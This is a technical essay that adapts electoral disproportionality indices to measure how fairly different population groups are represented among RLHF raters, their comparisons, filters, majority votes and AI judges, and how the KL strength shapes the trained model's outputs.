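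Renwick asked friends on Facebook, in a test he calls entirely unscientific, and most found a UKIP-type result more unfair. He concluded that ratios capture disproportionality in itself, since people judge whether something is large against the size they expect, while absolute gaps capture its effects on government. He held this view tentatively because, as far as he could tell, nobody used the Sainte-Laguë index, and he asked readers to tell him if there was a good reason. Hanretty has since built on the index, describing it as the one that takes the unfairness in disproportionality most seriously.

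The distinction applies fairly well to raters, with group B in the position of the Liberal Democrats. B's data share is 10 points below its population share, the largest shortfall in the example, but its members still have two-thirds of their proportional weight. Group C is only 7 points short, but its members have less than a third of theirs. C therefore has the stronger complaint if we are asking how the company treats each group's members.

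The effect on the pooled data is another matter. Suppose everyone prefers one answer except the members of B. In the population 70% prefer it, and in the data 80% do. If only C's members dissent, the figures are 90 and 97%. B's missing weight therefore distorts the overall picture more than C's does. More generally, if a fraction $x_i$ of group $i$ prefers an answer, and the raters from each group are typical of it, the data overstate the answer's support by

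$$\sum_i (s_i-p_i)\,x_i.$$

The Loosemore–Hanby index puts an upper limit on how far the data can misstate the population's preference on any question, which is probably the closest thing in training to Renwick's effect on government. The misstatement reaches 17 points when everyone in A prefers the answer and nobody in B or C does.

The Sainte-Laguë index also limits this error. With the index written as a fraction, the error can't exceed the standard deviation of $x_i$ across the population multiplied by the square root of the index, which is 0.36 in the example. This limit can be far below 17 points when the groups barely differ in what they prefer. An analyst who has some idea of how much the groups disagree can therefore learn something about the whole from the ratio index too, so Renwick separates the indices' uses a little too sharply.

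In parliaments, the indices mostly rise and fall together. Across Gallagher's 82 elections, the Sainte-Laguë index had a correlation of 0.97 with both the Gallagher and Loosemore–Hanby indices and 0.88 with Rae's. The D'Hondt index had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.51 with the other indices, or 0.77 to 0.83 after he left out parties below 5%. Democratic Audit's *The 2015 election has been described as the most disproportional ever* reports correlations above 0.98 between Gallagher, Loosemore–Hanby and Sainte-Laguë across small clusters of British constituencies. But in elections a large party usually gains while small ones lose, so large absolute gaps and extreme ratios tend to occur together. A company that recruits extra raters from a few small groups breaks that pattern, so these correlations are weak evidence of how closely the indices would agree in that case.

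### Formal tests of an index

Another way to choose an index is to list the criteria it should meet and check which indices meet them. *Mapping the Indices of Seats–Votes Disproportionality and Inter-Election Volatility* compares 19 indices using 12 criteria, which include using every party's figures, running from 0 to 1, not depending on the number of parties and being simple to compute. The D'Hondt index came last, meeting three and a half of them. Colignatus (2017), in *Comparing votes and seats with cosine, sine and sign*, considers most of the criteria technical and the two about transfers between parties and grouping small parties together the most substantive.

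The criterion about transfers comes from the study of incomes, where Dalton's principle holds that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, should reduce measured inequality. For seats, it is hard to decide which party is richer. In Taagepera and Grofman's example, three parties have 50, 40 and 10% of the votes. The table shows what happens when one point of seat share moves between them.

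| Seat shares | Loosemore–Hanby | Gallagher | Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 15 (starting point) | 15 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 59, 25, 16 (largest to smallest) | 15 | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| 61, 25, 14 (smallest to largest) | 15 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| 59, 26, 15 (largest to middle) | 14 | 12.3 | 9.0 |

The largest party is more over-represented by excess points (10 against 5), but the smallest is more over-represented by ratio (1.5 times its proportional share against 1.2 times). Taagepera and Grofman wrote that "the mind baulks" at giving still more seats to a party already 50% over its share and calling the result less disproportional. They suggested that deviation from proportionality and inequality may be different notions.

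Let $a_i$ be a group's advantage ratio and $g_i$ its gap, $s_i - p_i$. Moving a very small share $\varepsilon$ from group $i$ to group $j$ changes the Sainte-Laguë index by $2\varepsilon(a_j - a_i)$ and the square of the Gallagher index by $\varepsilon(g_j - g_i)$. The Sainte-Laguë index therefore falls whenever the receiving group has the lower ratio, and the Gallagher index falls whenever it has the lower gap, so each index satisfies Dalton's principle under its own definition of richer. If the giving group has more than its proportional share and the receiving group has less, both indices fall, as in the last row. The two indices can disagree only when both groups are above their proportional shares or both are below, and such transfers leave the Loosemore–Hanby index unchanged.

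According to Colignatus, Josh Goldenberg and Stephen Fisher's *The Sainte-Laguë index of disproportionality and Dalton's principle of transfers* (2019) showed that the index sometimes violates the principle when one counts excess seats, contrary to what Taagepera and Grofman had claimed. Its counterexample was the UK election of 2010. Colignatus is also sceptical of the test itself. In the disputed transfers, one party moves closer to proportionality while another moves away, so he doubts that they tell us much about whether the overall result becomes more proportional.

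There is a fairly good reason to compare groups of raters by ratio. Dalton was comparing people, and the advantage ratio measures influence per person. A group with 50% of the population spreads a 10-point surplus over five times as many people as a group with 10%. It is therefore not a defect that the Sainte-Laguë index violates Dalton's principle when one compares total surpluses. Colignatus would resist applying this argument to parliaments, where he wants to compare individual representatives rather than parties, but in preference training the individuals at stake are members of the population.

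*Measuring disproportionality, volatility and malapportionment* takes a different route. Koppel and Diskin define the principle of transfers so that the ambiguity disappears, and then show that a measure based on the cosine satisfies it along with all their other properties. The cosine treats the two sets of shares as arrows and measures the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

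When rater shares are proportional to population shares, the two arrows point the same way and their cosine is 1. If all the raters come from outside the target population, the arrows are at right angles and the cosine is 0, however many groups there are, so the measure has no ceiling like the Gallagher index's. In the example, the angle is 8.3 degrees for pool shares and 13.5 degrees for data shares. The data-share angle rises to 14.2 degrees after the company replaces 200 of B's comparisons with 200 of C's. The cosine therefore agrees with the Gallagher index on the case that motivated the use of ratios, and it doesn't measure influence per head even though it satisfies a formal list of properties.

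Colignatus's index is 10 times the square root of the sine of the same angle. The square root stretches the low end of the scale, because he thinks the plain geometry understates how much people notice small disproportionalities. In the example, pool shares score 3.8 out of 10 and data shares score 4.8, which look rather closer together than on the other indices.

Borooah (2002), in *The Proportionality of Electoral Systems*, argues outright that measuring proportionality is the same task as measuring inequality in seats-to-votes ratios. He adapts an index that the economist Anthony Atkinson devised for incomes in 1970, and applies it to Irish elections from 1923 to 1997. Putting advantage ratios in place of incomes in Atkinson's formula, and counting each group by its population share, gives

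$$\text{Atkinson} = 1 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\,a_i^{\,1-\epsilon}\Big)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}.$$

The analyst chooses $\epsilon$, which sets how much extra weight the index gives to people with the least influence. At $\epsilon = 0$ the index is always zero, and as $\epsilon$ grows it approaches 1 minus the smallest ratio. At $\epsilon = 1$ the index is defined by the formula's limit, $1 - \prod_i a_i^{p_i}$. For the example's data shares, the index is 4% with $\epsilon = 0.5$, 9% with $\epsilon = 1$ and 20% with $\epsilon = 2$. The 20% means that, judged with $\epsilon = 2$, the actual distribution of influence is as good as one in which everybody had equal influence, 20% below the current average.

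The parameter $\epsilon$ in Borooah's index makes a value judgement explicit, and the index penalises exclusion more heavily than Sainte-Laguë's does, perhaps too heavily. With $\epsilon$ at 1 or above, a single group with no data sends the index to 100%, even if the group is a thousandth of the population. Gallagher dismissed an index derived from the method used for the US House of Representatives as useless for elections because of a similar problem, since it becomes infinite when any party has no seats. An analyst with many small groups would have to keep $\epsilon$ below 1 or merge some of the groups. Borooah reports that his index satisfies all the criteria proposed in the literature, but those criteria don't determine which $\epsilon$ to use.

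### Tiny groups

Dividing by $p_i$ makes the Sainte-Laguë index sensitive to small groups, as intended, but that sensitivity has no limit. Gallagher compares a party that wins 55% of the seats with 50.1% of the votes to one that wins 5% of the seats with 0.1% of the votes. Both are over-represented by 4.9 percentage points, but the large party adds 0.48 to the index and the small one adds 240. Because the index has no upper limit, its values are harder to interpret than those of an index that stops at 100.

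If a group has no population share, the formula divides by zero. Hanretty mentions a Taiwanese party that won two seats in 2012 without running in the list vote, which left the index undefined. The equivalent for training data is a rater from a country the model won't serve. An analyst can report the share of such raters separately and calculate the index for the rest.

The value also depends on how finely the statistics divide the population. In an example from Taagepera and Grofman that Colignatus reproduces, three large parties have 40, 30 and 20% of the votes and 50, 30 and 10% of the seats. A fourth has 9% of the votes and no seats, and ten tiny parties each have 0.1% of the votes and 1% of the seats. The Sainte-Laguë index is 97.5. It falls to 7.5 if the fourth party and the ten tiny ones are grouped as "other", which has 10% of both votes and seats. The Gallagher index falls only from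 12 to 10. Gallagher found the same dependence in real election results. The elections in Iceland in 1979 and Ireland in February 1982 had the best Sainte-Laguë scores in his data, and in both, every party or group listed in the results had won a seat.

Someone who wants a rater pool to look more representative can merge small nationalities until the index drops. An analyst can also inflate the index unintentionally by splitting a pool of 100 raters into groups so small that most contain nobody and a few contain one person. A group with 0.1% of the population will usually have no rater in such a pool and add 0.1 to the index. About one time in ten it will have at least one, and a single rater adds 8.1.

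Heinrich, Pukelsheim and Schwingenschlögl (2004), in *Sainte-Laguë's chi-square divergence for the rounding of probabilities*, studied how large the index is when rounding is the only source of disproportionality, assuming that all divisions of the population are equally likely. As the number of categories grows, the index's distribution approaches a heavy-tailed Lévy-stable law. A few very small categories can therefore dominate the total even when the allocation is as close to proportional as whole numbers permit.

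### How much disproportionality chance alone produces

The Sainte-Laguë index is sensitive, but statisticians already know how it behaves under random sampling, which is an important advantage when the rater pool is small. Heinrich and colleagues classify it as a chi-square divergence. When shares are expressed as fractions, multiplying the index by the number of raters gives the statistic in Pearson's chi-squared test, which checks whether observed counts are compatible with expected ones.

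If a company draws $n$ raters at random, a group's pool share varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. The index divides this by $p_i$, leaving $(1-p_i)/n$. Summing over $k$ groups gives the average value for a fair draw:

$$\frac{k-1}{n}.$$

If raters are drawn at random from the population, the index's expected value depends only on the number of groups and raters, not on the groups' sizes. With 100 raters, it is 0.02 for three groups and 0.19 for twenty, or 2 and 19 with shares in per cent. The same pool can therefore look far worse merely because the analyst has divided it into more groups.

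The pool shares in the example have a score of 5.0, which is 2.5 times the level expected by chance. The chi-squared statistic is $100 \times 0.05 = 5.0$, with two degrees of freedom, and a fair draw would produce a value at least this high about 8% of the time. The conventional 5% threshold corresponds to a score of 6.0. The company's recruitment may well be biased, but these 100 raters aren't strong evidence of it. If 1,000 raters had the same shares, the statistic would be 50, and chance would not be a plausible explanation.

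For data shares, 0.1305 should be multiplied by the effective number of raters rather than by the 10,000 comparisons, because the company independently drew only 100 people, who each contributed dozens of comparisons. When raters do unequal amounts of work, the effective number is the square of the total number of comparisons divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's number. In the example this is 97.6, so the chance level is 2.05. The statistic becomes about 12.7, and a value at least that large would occur less than 0.2% of the time if each rater's group were a random draw unrelated to workload. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the skew in the data shares, although it could explain the skew in the pool shares.

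Real workloads are often far less even than those in the example. If 10 of 100 raters did half the work, the effective number of raters would be 36 and the chance level for three groups would rise to 5.6, above the example's score for pool shares. A dataset such as HH, with 115 raters, could have quite a high index even if recruitment were unbiased.

The developer trains on the raters who turned up, so a skew in their shares matters for this model even if chance can explain it. Group C has five raters instead of ten, whether the cause was bad luck or a bad recruitment plan. The test is relevant to whether the company should change how it recruits.

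### Matching the index to the question

No index does everything, and the choice is easier after deciding what one wants to know.

| Question | Measure | Pool shares | Data shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much weight must move between groups? | Loosemore–Hanby | 10 | 17 |
| Are there a few large gaps? | Gallagher, beside Loosemore–Hanby | 8.66 | 14.80 |
| How unequal is influence per head? | Sainte-Laguë | 5.0 | 13.05 |
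| Could the skew be chance? | Sainte-Laguë against its chance level | 5.0 against 2.0 | 13.05 against 2.05 |
| How does the worst-served group fare? | Smallest ratio | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| How much must the data grow to become proportional? | Largest ratio | 1.17 | 1.28 |

The Atkinson index is worth adding when people can agree on how much priority to give the worst-off. The cosine seems useful mainly for comparing populations that differ greatly in how fragmented they are. Hanretty's extension of the Sainte-Laguë index to people who cast two votes may also help with raters who belong to several groups.

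For an ordinary training dataset, the Loosemore–Hanby index and the full list of advantage ratios would be a sensible minimum to report. The index can be interpreted directly in terms of comparisons, and it puts an upper bound on the error in the pooled preferences. The ratios show which groups' influence is underrepresented and by how much.

The choice of index can affect which group a company collects more data from. Suppose the company can afford 300 more comparisons and must take them all from B or all from C. Either way, the Loosemore–Hanby index for data shares drops from 17 to 14.8. Taking them from B gives a lower Gallagher index (12.8, compared with 13.2 for C), but taking them from C gives a lower Sainte-Laguë index (9.1, compared with 10.6 for B) and nearly doubles C's ratio to 0.58. If the company mainly wants to treat members of each group equally, it should spend the money on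 C.

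## From population to training data: recruitment, workload and filtering

Group C makes up 10% of the population but only 3% of the data, and this gap arises before its members' preferences are considered. A close parallel in elections is malapportionment, where districts hold seats out of proportion to their populations. California has about 39 million people and Wyoming fewer than 600,000, yet each state elects two US senators, so a resident of Wyoming counts for more than 60 times as much as a resident of California. Malapportionment depends on where people live and not on how they vote, so it differs from the distortion that arises when votes within districts turn into seats. The Loosemore–Hanby formula can measure malapportionment, with districts in place of parties.

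In preference training, rater groups are like electoral districts, and their shares of the data are like seats. But a district keeps its seats however few of its residents vote, whereas a rater group loses weight in the training loss if its members complete fewer comparisons. Raters, unlike voters, must also pass quality checks. A group can therefore lose influence at several stages between the population and the training data.

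### How the losses multiply

Write $q_i$ for a group's pool share. Its advantage ratio for data then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{s_i}{p_i} = \frac{q_i}{p_i}\times\frac{s_i}{q_i}.$$

The first factor is the effect of recruitment, and the second is the effect of workload. If all comparisons have equal weight, the second factor equals the group's average number of comparisons per rater divided by the whole pool's average (100 in the example).

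| Group | Recruitment | Workload | Data-share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 / 60 = 1.17 | 110 / 100 = 1.10 | 1.28 |
| B | 25 / 30 = 0.83 | 80 / 100 = 0.80 | 0.67 |
| C | 5 / 10 = 0.50 | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each later step adds a factor of the same kind. If the company discards some comparisons, the factor is the fraction of the group's comparisons it keeps, divided by the fraction it keeps overall. If it weights the loss, the factor is the average weight on the group's comparisons divided by the average weight on all comparisons.

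Because the factors multiply, a later step can make up for an earlier one. If C's raters had each done twice the average amount of work, C would have had its full 10% of the data despite the poor recruitment. A group with no raters is the exception, because its recruitment factor is zero.

The disproportionality indices don't combine as simply. In the next table, the recruitment score compares population shares with pool shares, and the workload score compares pool shares with data shares.

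| Index | Recruitment | Workload | Sum | Actual value for data shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore–Hanby | 10 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| Gallagher | 8.66 | 6.24 | 14.90 | 14.80 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 13.05 |

The Loosemore–Hanby values add up here only because both steps favour A at the expense of B and C. If the workloads had exactly cancelled the skew in recruitment, each step would have scored 10 and the data shares 0. In general, the final Loosemore–Hanby or Gallagher value lies between the difference and the sum of the values for the two steps. The Sainte-Laguë index can exceed the sum, mainly because it squares the gaps, and when two gaps are in the same direction, the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares.

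Taking logarithms of the ratios gives a breakdown that adds up. By this measure, recruitment explains 58% of C's shortfall and 45% of B's. The company should therefore start by finding more raters to help C, but for B it would gain slightly more by getting the existing raters to do as much as everyone else.

### Who gets recruited

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, was designed to record individual people's preferences on topics where values differ. Its raters wrote their own prompts, and the data link each choice to the rater who made it. According to Zhang and colleagues, 473 of the 1,500 raters form samples of the US and UK that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The rest fall outside those samples, so anyone training on the whole pool can't assume that it is proportional to any particular population. Only 1% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

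For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked a data vendor for raters who matched the users of generative AI in five countries by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but the mix who did the work was different. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call. The vendor screened for some English because the instructions and the written explanations used to check quality were in English, even though two-thirds of the comparisons are in other languages. People in Brazil or India who speak no English therefore had almost no chance of being recruited. Education was the hardest trait to match. In France, half the raters had at least some graduate education, and fewer than 7% had stopped at secondary school or earlier.

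The pool of Indian raters is a real example of how the ratios multiply. The team aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the 1,192 raters were men and 30% were women, which gives women a ratio of 0.60. The team later selected a balanced subset of 775 people. Judging from the published percentages, it kept about half of the men and 97% of the women. Women were therefore kept at 1.5 times the average rate, which raises their ratio to 0.90 (0.60 × 1.5).

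Balancing the raters within each country doesn't make the pool proportional across countries. The next table compares the raters with rough current populations of 1,450 million for India, 340 million for the US, 212 million for Brazil, 68 million for France and 59 million for Italy.

| Country | Raters | Pool share | Share of combined population | Advantage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 33% | 68% | 0.5 |
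| Brazil | 703 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| United States | 672 | 19% | 16% | 1.2 |
| Italy | 531 | 15% | 3% | 5.3 |
| France | 505 | 14% | 3% | 4.4 |

The Loosemore–Hanby index is 35, and an Italian has about 11 times the weight of an Indian. The dataset serves partly to compare countries and needs enough raters from each, so this imbalance isn't a fault. It would become a problem if a developer pooled all the raters' comparisons to train one model and described the result as representative of the five countries together. The figures would change if the target population were AI users, who may be distributed across the five countries very differently from the general population.

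Balancing a pool on some traits can leave others skewed. Among the American raters in Community Alignment, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In the subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, the gap was slightly wider, at 34% and 14.5%.

The early commercial pools were much smaller, and their developers didn't try to match a population. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI surveyed 21 of its raters and found that they were more likely to be white and American, although 30% were Filipino. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. About 53% were Southeast Asian and 32% white. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi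 and 17% American. OpenAI noted that it could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, which rules out the most direct way to make a pool proportional.

Advantage ratios calculated from these figures would be unreliable. Filipinos make up about 1.4% of the world's population, so a pool share of 22% would give them a ratio of about 15. But InstructGPT's target population was arguably OpenAI's customers, whose nationalities are unknown, and one respondent more or less would change the pool share by about five points. Secondary accounts have presented the figures as more certain than they are. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) puts Filipinos and Bangladeshis at half of all OpenAI's crowd workers, but the survey found 44% among the few who replied. The paper also describes Anthropic's raters as largely white.

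Anthropic recruited its raters mainly from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company also tried workers from other countries but found their data considerably lower in quality, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. This decision probably affected the influence of people outside the US more than all the later steps in the process.

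### How much each rater contributes

At one stage of the same Anthropic project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. Anthropic then built up a group of around 30 selected workers, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, so the workload ratios were about 1.65 for Mechanical Turk and 0.35 for Upwork. Those on Mechanical Turk chose to do more work, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded speed, whereas it could pay Upwork workers by the hour. If the two platforms attract different kinds of people, the method of payment affected whose preferences the model learned.

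Such concentration also reduces the effective number of raters. HH, the public dataset from this project, had 115 raters. If 20 of them supplied 80% of the comparisons in equal amounts, and the other 95 split the rest equally, the effective number would be only about 31, and the chance level of the Sainte-Laguë index for three groups would be about 6.5.

Workloads were much more even in Community Alignment. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the most prolific completed 249. Conversations lasted two to four turns with one choice per turn, so that person supplied at most 996 of the 233,319 comparisons, or 0.4%. In PRISM, the median rater completed 6 conversations, and the mean number of comparisons per rater, 18, is close to the median number. Neither dataset's median shows whether some groups did more than others, because a group's workload factor depends on that group's average.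 A researcher could calculate this average from either dataset, since both link comparisons to individual raters.

### Whose comparisons survive

Developers discard raters and comparisons to improve quality, but their rules can affect some groups more than others. OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Suppose a company made this a strict rule and required candidates to agree with its researchers on at least 75% of 50 comparisons. If members of group A agree 80% of the time and members of group C 70% of the time, about 81% of A's candidates would pass, but only 22% of C's. A fairly small difference in taste would make A's candidates 3.7 times as likely to be hired.

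Anthropic chose its preferred workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. This avoids screening for the researchers' opinions, though it may well favour more educated workers. Anthropic didn't filter on agreement with its researchers. When it checked afterwards, its raters agreed with them only about 63% of the time, so a 75% cutoff would probably have excluded many raters.

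A filter can also remove individual comparisons. Anthropic's raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the company dropped every comparison with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally. A group that tends to use the middle of the scale would lose more data under this rule. In the running example, suppose C's raters give the weakest mark 40% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. The filter keeps 180 of C's 300 comparisons and 7,760 of the other 9,700. C's factor for this step is 0.60 / 0.794, or 0.76, and its advantage ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

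The best recent evidence on filtering comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They looked for raters who had scored very similar material more than once, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 20% of such pairs were inconsistent. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, 36% of pairs were inconsistent.

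In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who applied such a filter would therefore get noticeably stricter labels, and might see the change only as an improvement in quality.

The inconsistent raters may not hold more permissive views, although Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that they do. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to pass the consistency test. Careless scoring also pulls a person's average towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the average if most of the prompts are quite harmful. Either effect could produce part of the 13-point difference. The study covers ratings of harm, so the size of the effect on comparisons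 between answers is unknown.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter affects groups fairly evenly, although small effects remain possible. A developer could therefore apply this filter, find that every demographic group had kept its share of the data, and still have changed the verdict on nearly a fifth of the prompts. An index calculated by age or ethnicity would miss the people who lost influence, because what they shared was a certain way of answering.

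Other checks could be less neutral. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters for failing attention tests or for repeatedly giving poor explanations of their choices. The attention tests had one obviously relevant answer among four, so they shouldn't penalize unusual opinions. But the explanations had to be in English, which puts Hindi or Portuguese speakers with weaker English at a disadvantage. To find out whether such a filter is biased, an analyst needs the number of raters in each group before and after filtering.

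### Majority votes

When several raters judge the same pair of answers, developers commonly train on the majority's choice. This can remove a minority's preferences from the data before the reward model is trained. Suppose all members of a minority prefer one answer, everyone else prefers the other, and the developer assigns raters to prompts at random. The table shows how often the minority's choice becomes the training label.

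| Minority's share of individual labels | One rater per prompt | Three raters, majority vote | Five raters, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 23% | 23% | 13% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

The first row shows group C with its actual share of the data, and the second shows it with the 10% it would have in a proportional dataset. Comparing them shows that better recruitment doesn't help C much if the company then takes majority votes. Hiring more raters per prompt reduces the minority's influence further.

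Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose makers had originally published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. In a sample they examined by hand, most disagreements came from unclear prompts or matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of MultiPref's disagreements and 24% of HelpSteer2's. These figures suggest that majority voting, though a sensible way to correct mistakes, mostly overrules people who wanted something else.

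However, *Diverging Preferences* classifies disagreements by cause, not by who was in the minority. No group loses much if different people are outvoted each time, but majority voting removes a group's preferences almost completely if that group loses on most of the contested prompts. The table describes that extreme case, and real groups will usually fall between these cases because their members disagree among themselves.

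Some developers go further and discard the contested pairs. HelpSteer2's original release, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement. This leaves all sides equally without influence on the missing pairs, but it removes the prompts on which proportional influence matters most. The trained model's behavior on such prompts then depends on how it generalizes from less contested ones.

Data share is hard to define after a majority vote. If an analyst divides each label's weight equally among everyone who voted, C keeps its 3% even though the vote has removed nearly all its dissent. If the analyst credits only raters who voted with the majority, C's share depends on how often it agrees with the majority. It is better to report how often each group's preferred answer became the label on prompts where the groups disagreed, which requires the individual raters' labels.

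Keeping every individual label doesn't ensure that a reward model will distinguish agreement from disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* reports that a model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores scored the favoured answer an average of 1.57 points higher where raters agreed and 1.22 points higher where they diverged. Models trained on all the individual labels also failed to separate the two cases clearly.

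### Labels from AI judges

Some comparisons involve no human rater. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early Anthropic project, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model, guided by a written list of principles, to judge which answers were less harmful. Cost now strongly favours AI judgements. Lambert estimates that a human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. He adds that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

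An AI judge has no population share, so it isn't obvious how to include it in the calculation. One approach is to treat it as a group from outside the target population. If 60% of the comparisons come from a judge and the rest from the raters in the example, every group's advantage ratio is multiplied by 0.4, which gives 0.51 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.12 for C. The Loosemore–Hanby index rises from 17 to 60. The index then measures how much weight people have given up, but it would be the same whether the judge reproduced the population's preferences perfectly or ignored them.

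Another approach is to test how often the judge's choices match each group's on contested prompts, and to divide its weight among the groups accordingly. This measures agreement rather than influence. One could also trace the judge's preferences to sources such as the raters whose comparisons trained it and the staff who wrote its principles. That would come closest to answering the causal question, but it requires the same kind of training information that is already missing for the main model. For a practical report, it seems best to state the judge's share of the comparisons separately, calculate the indices for the human comparisons, and include any agreement test results.

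Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but a lot of bias. If a single AI judge supplied 60% of the comparisons, it would count as one very prolific rater, and the effective number of raters in the example would fall from 97.6 to about 2.8. Any quirk in that judge would affect most of the dataset, and buying more comparisons wouldn't average it out.

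Automated scoring can also disadvantage a group that no one meant to exclude. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and on the same pairs translated by software into African American Language. On the translated pairs, the models picked the human-preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The models also tended to score the translated texts lower, but results on human-written texts were mixed, so unnatural translations may explain some of the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the bias came from the raters or from the text the models learned from before preference training.

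### What outsiders cannot calculate

Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of September 2026, he knew of no open model whose developer had released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Meta researchers published detailed tables on the raters for Community Alignment, an open research dataset, but these don't describe the raters behind a commercial chatbot. *Rejected Dialects* also notes that little is known about who labels most reward datasets.

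Even available datasets often lack important fields. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), records of who made each comparison are not reliably available, workload information is usually missing, and logs of which tasks went to which raters are often absent. The paper seeks these records to study whether stress changes raters' judgements, but they are also needed to calculate each rater group's share of the data.

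Anthropic surveyed its early raters anonymously and kept no personal identifiers with their demographic answers. This protected the raters' privacy, but it also means that nobody can match a group's members to their comparisons. OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT was anonymous too. Researchers can use both surveys to estimate each group's share of the rater pool, but it may be impossible to calculate the effects of workload or filtering.

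When workloads are unequal, a group's share of the rater pool is a poor guide to its share of the data. Suppose a company reveals that 5 of its 100 raters belong to group C, and that 20 of the 100 did 80% of the work. If C's five raters are all among the busy 20, and the work is evenly divided within each part of the pool, C has 20% of the data. If all five are among the other 80, C has 1.25%. If C makes up 10% of the population, its advantage ratio could be as low as 0.125 or as high as 2, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the group had more or less than its proportional influence.

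To settle this, a company would need to publish, for each group, the number of people invited, the number who took part, the comparisons they completed, the comparisons that survived filtering, and their total weight in the loss. It could do so without releasing any comparisons or identifying any rater, though it would have to merge very small groups to protect privacy. It would also have to collect raters' demographic details in a way that lets it calculate these totals, which the anonymous surveys of 2022 did not allow.

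## How the training rule turns data share into outcome share

Suppose the company in the example fixes its recruitment, workloads and filters, so that groups A, B and C supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the comparisons. The Loosemore–Hanby index for data shares is now 0. The trained model could still give A's preferred answer 98% of the time, because preference training doesn't copy the split in the data. The KL strength, β, largely determines how far the model's answers depart from that split.

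### Two possible answers

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. Everyone in A prefers the first, and everyone in B and C prefers the second. Write $d$ for the fraction of the training weight that favours the first answer, here 0.6. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted chance of preferring the first answer equals $d$, which requires

$$r_1 - r_2 = \log\frac{d}{1-d}.$$

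Substituting this difference into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},1}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},2}}\left(\frac{d}{1-d}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the first factor is 1, and the model's odds are the odds in the data raised to the power 1/β. The formula also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. B and C want the same answer here, so the table combines them into one group with 40% of the population. Its last column uses the company's original data, in which A had 77% of the weight.

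| KL strength β | Exponent 1/β | Outcome share of A's answer | Loosemore–Hanby | Advantage ratio of B and C | Loosemore–Hanby with the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55.1% | 4.9 | 1.12 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 60.0% | 0 | 1.00 | 17.0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 69.2% | 9.2 | 0.77 | 31.8 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 77.1% | 17.1 | 0.57 | 37.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98.3% | 38.3 | 0.04 | 40.0 |

With proportional data, training produces a proportional model only when β = 1. At β = 1/3, training adds about 17 points of disproportionality, as much as all the company's recruitment and workload problems combined. When β is above 1, the penalty keeps the model so close to its starting point, which favors no answer over another, that the minority gets more than its share.

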